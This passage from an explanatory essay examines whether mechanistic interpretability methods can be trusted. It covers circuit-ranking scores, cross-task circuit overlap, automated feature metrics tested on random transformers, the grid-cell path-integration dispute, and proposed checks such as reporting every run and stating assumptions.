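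With signals from other prompts, the score did well, ranking the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of these comparisons on any task. In those cases, the two circuits differed on average by less than half a percentage point in the share of the model's answers they reproduced. With zeros, the score failed badly on some tasks. On one of them it ranked the worse circuit higher 71.7% of the time, and those circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. The built-in circuit reproduced 99.89% of the answers, so it must have been the better one in nearly all of those cases, which means the score usually ranked a correct explanation below a very poor one.

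Error rates may be higher than these in ordinary language models. Among circuits found by search programs, when the score was computed using signals from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 8.7% of InterpBench pairs and 18.0% of language-model pairs. The two groups differ in their tasks and candidate circuits as well as their models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to InterpBench's built-in algorithms. But if a method fails on models whose algorithms we know, we have little reason to trust it on other models.

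### Testing one task's circuit on another

A circuit found for one task should explain an unrelated task poorly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used this expectation to test ablation on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and indirect object identification, in five models with about two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components that seemed to matter most. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples.

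When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, a median of 88.6% of those selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. For most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. On average, though, it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. Someone who mistook the Boolean logic circuit for the addition circuit could therefore have obtained an ablation result that seemed to confirm the mistake.

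Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem: they were specific to their tasks but left out most of what the model used on any one example. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the shared circuit.

These figures come from one search method. A second method showed the same contrast but found different circuits. Only 23% of the components that either method selected for a task appeared in both circuits. Circuits that the first method found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

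Much of the overlap between tasks probably comes from components that the model needs for almost everything. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were blocks of neurons. Li and Subramani point out that such reuse may be a real feature of these models rather than a fault in the methods. Addition was a partial exception. Removing components in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. Such an ablation result is much better evidence that a circuit is involved in addition, though it doesn't show how the model adds.

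The circuit found also depends on the examples used to define the task. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this dependence by running a search program on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components it selects almost every time. Suppose each run drops each example with a probability of 90%, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs. Their theorem then guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to five examples won't change the decision to include that component.

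This protects against accidents of sampling but not against a bias that all the examples share. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, a water detector could pass the test and end up in the crocodile circuit.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has no learned algorithm, so if a test finds one there, the test is wrong. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible method failed this check completely, while the probes for Othello-GPT's board did much better.

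Sparse autoencoders, another popular tool, rewrite a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often score these features automatically by checking how well a short description of a feature predicts when it will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

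If random transformers score as well as trained ones, a high score is almost no evidence that a feature came from training. The description may still be accurate, because a random transformer passes on information about its input words, and one of its features could respond to the word "dog".

### Grid cells in thousands of networks

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about a match between artificial networks and the brain. Grid cells are brain cells that help animals navigate. Each one is active at many locations, which form a triangular grid across the floor of a room. Several teams reported that networks developed similar units when trained on path integration, which is tracking your position from your own speed and direction. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

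In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of them learned it, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. Even this figure is generous, because the researchers counted a network as a match if a single unit scored above a threshold, and they concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before.

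Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the networks had to report their position. They didn't appear when the networks gave coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They appeared only when the networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which was active near one location and suppressed in a ring around it. Real place cells don't have this ring, and many are active in several places. When the researchers made the simulated cells more varied, as real ones are, the networks still learned the task but no longer developed grid cells.

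The seed also mattered. Of 1,086 runs with a slightly different ring, only one produced grids as good as those from the successful target, and two others with the same settings as that run but different seeds did not.

The researchers they criticised had a substantial defence. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) states that the result requires both the ring and units whose activity is never negative. Under these conditions, three different network designs produced hexagonal grids, and a mathematical theory explained why. The stated conditions and the theory make this stronger evidence than a few successful runs would be. But one of the three designs didn't do path integration at all, which suggests that the simulated place cells were responsible for much of the effect.

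Members of the same team also replied to the criticism directly. According to their critics in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the team took the complaint to be about fine-tuning, argued that their theory already covered the new results, and showed that grid cells survived when the width of the simulated place cells varied from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that grids often disappeared over a wider range, from 8 to 20 centimetres. They said their main objection was that earlier papers had chosen an unlikely target and then presented grid cells as a natural result of path integration.

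A later review by Dorrell and Whittington (2026), *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, takes a position between the two sides. They don't consider sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem. But they note that adding path integration to the task makes the grids line up with one another, as they do in the brain. Path integration therefore probably helps explain grid cells, even though training a network on it doesn't usually produce them.

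### Reporting every run

If one network in ten develops grid cells, a researcher who trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²⁰). Readers need to know what share of all runs produced a match to judge how surprising it is.

That share also needs to be broken down by setting. The 10% figure combines targets that never produced grid cells with one that often did, so a different mix would have given a different percentage. The share of transformers with circular embeddings in Zhong and colleagues' study has the same limitation, but is still far more informative than a single example of a circular embedding.

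### Stating what a test assumes

The grid-cell dispute was partly about how prominently researchers should state a choice that their results depend on. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers who study circuits should be more open about what their results depend on. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support the proposed mechanism rather than another. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the circuit includes every route by which the behaviour arises, and that patching doesn't activate a dormant route.

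Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section listing these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight of the ten at least partly substituted a good score for an argument that the score identified the mechanism. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

They then had two people assess 30 papers, and again found no such section. This adds almost no evidence, because the assessors saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they would have found no such section even if every paper had one.

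Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. The audits can't show how often the unstated assumptions are false. But a reader who knows what a test assumes can at least look for a case where the assumption fails, as critics of patching did with dormant pathways.

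### Checks for a reported match

Five checks would make a reported match with a known algorithm much more convincing:

- Name a rival in advance. The case for matrix multiplication in permutation networks looked strong until another team proposed cosets.
- Run a test on which the two explanations disagree. For Clock and Pizza, that means using pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle.
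- Report all runs, including those that failed to learn the task or learned it another way, with separate figures for each setting.
- Apply the same test to an untrained network, with the same freedom to choose probes, coordinates and thresholds.
- Predict what will happen on a new task before training a network on it. If the algorithm for addition modulo a prime is right, for example, it should say what to expect when the task changes to multiplication.
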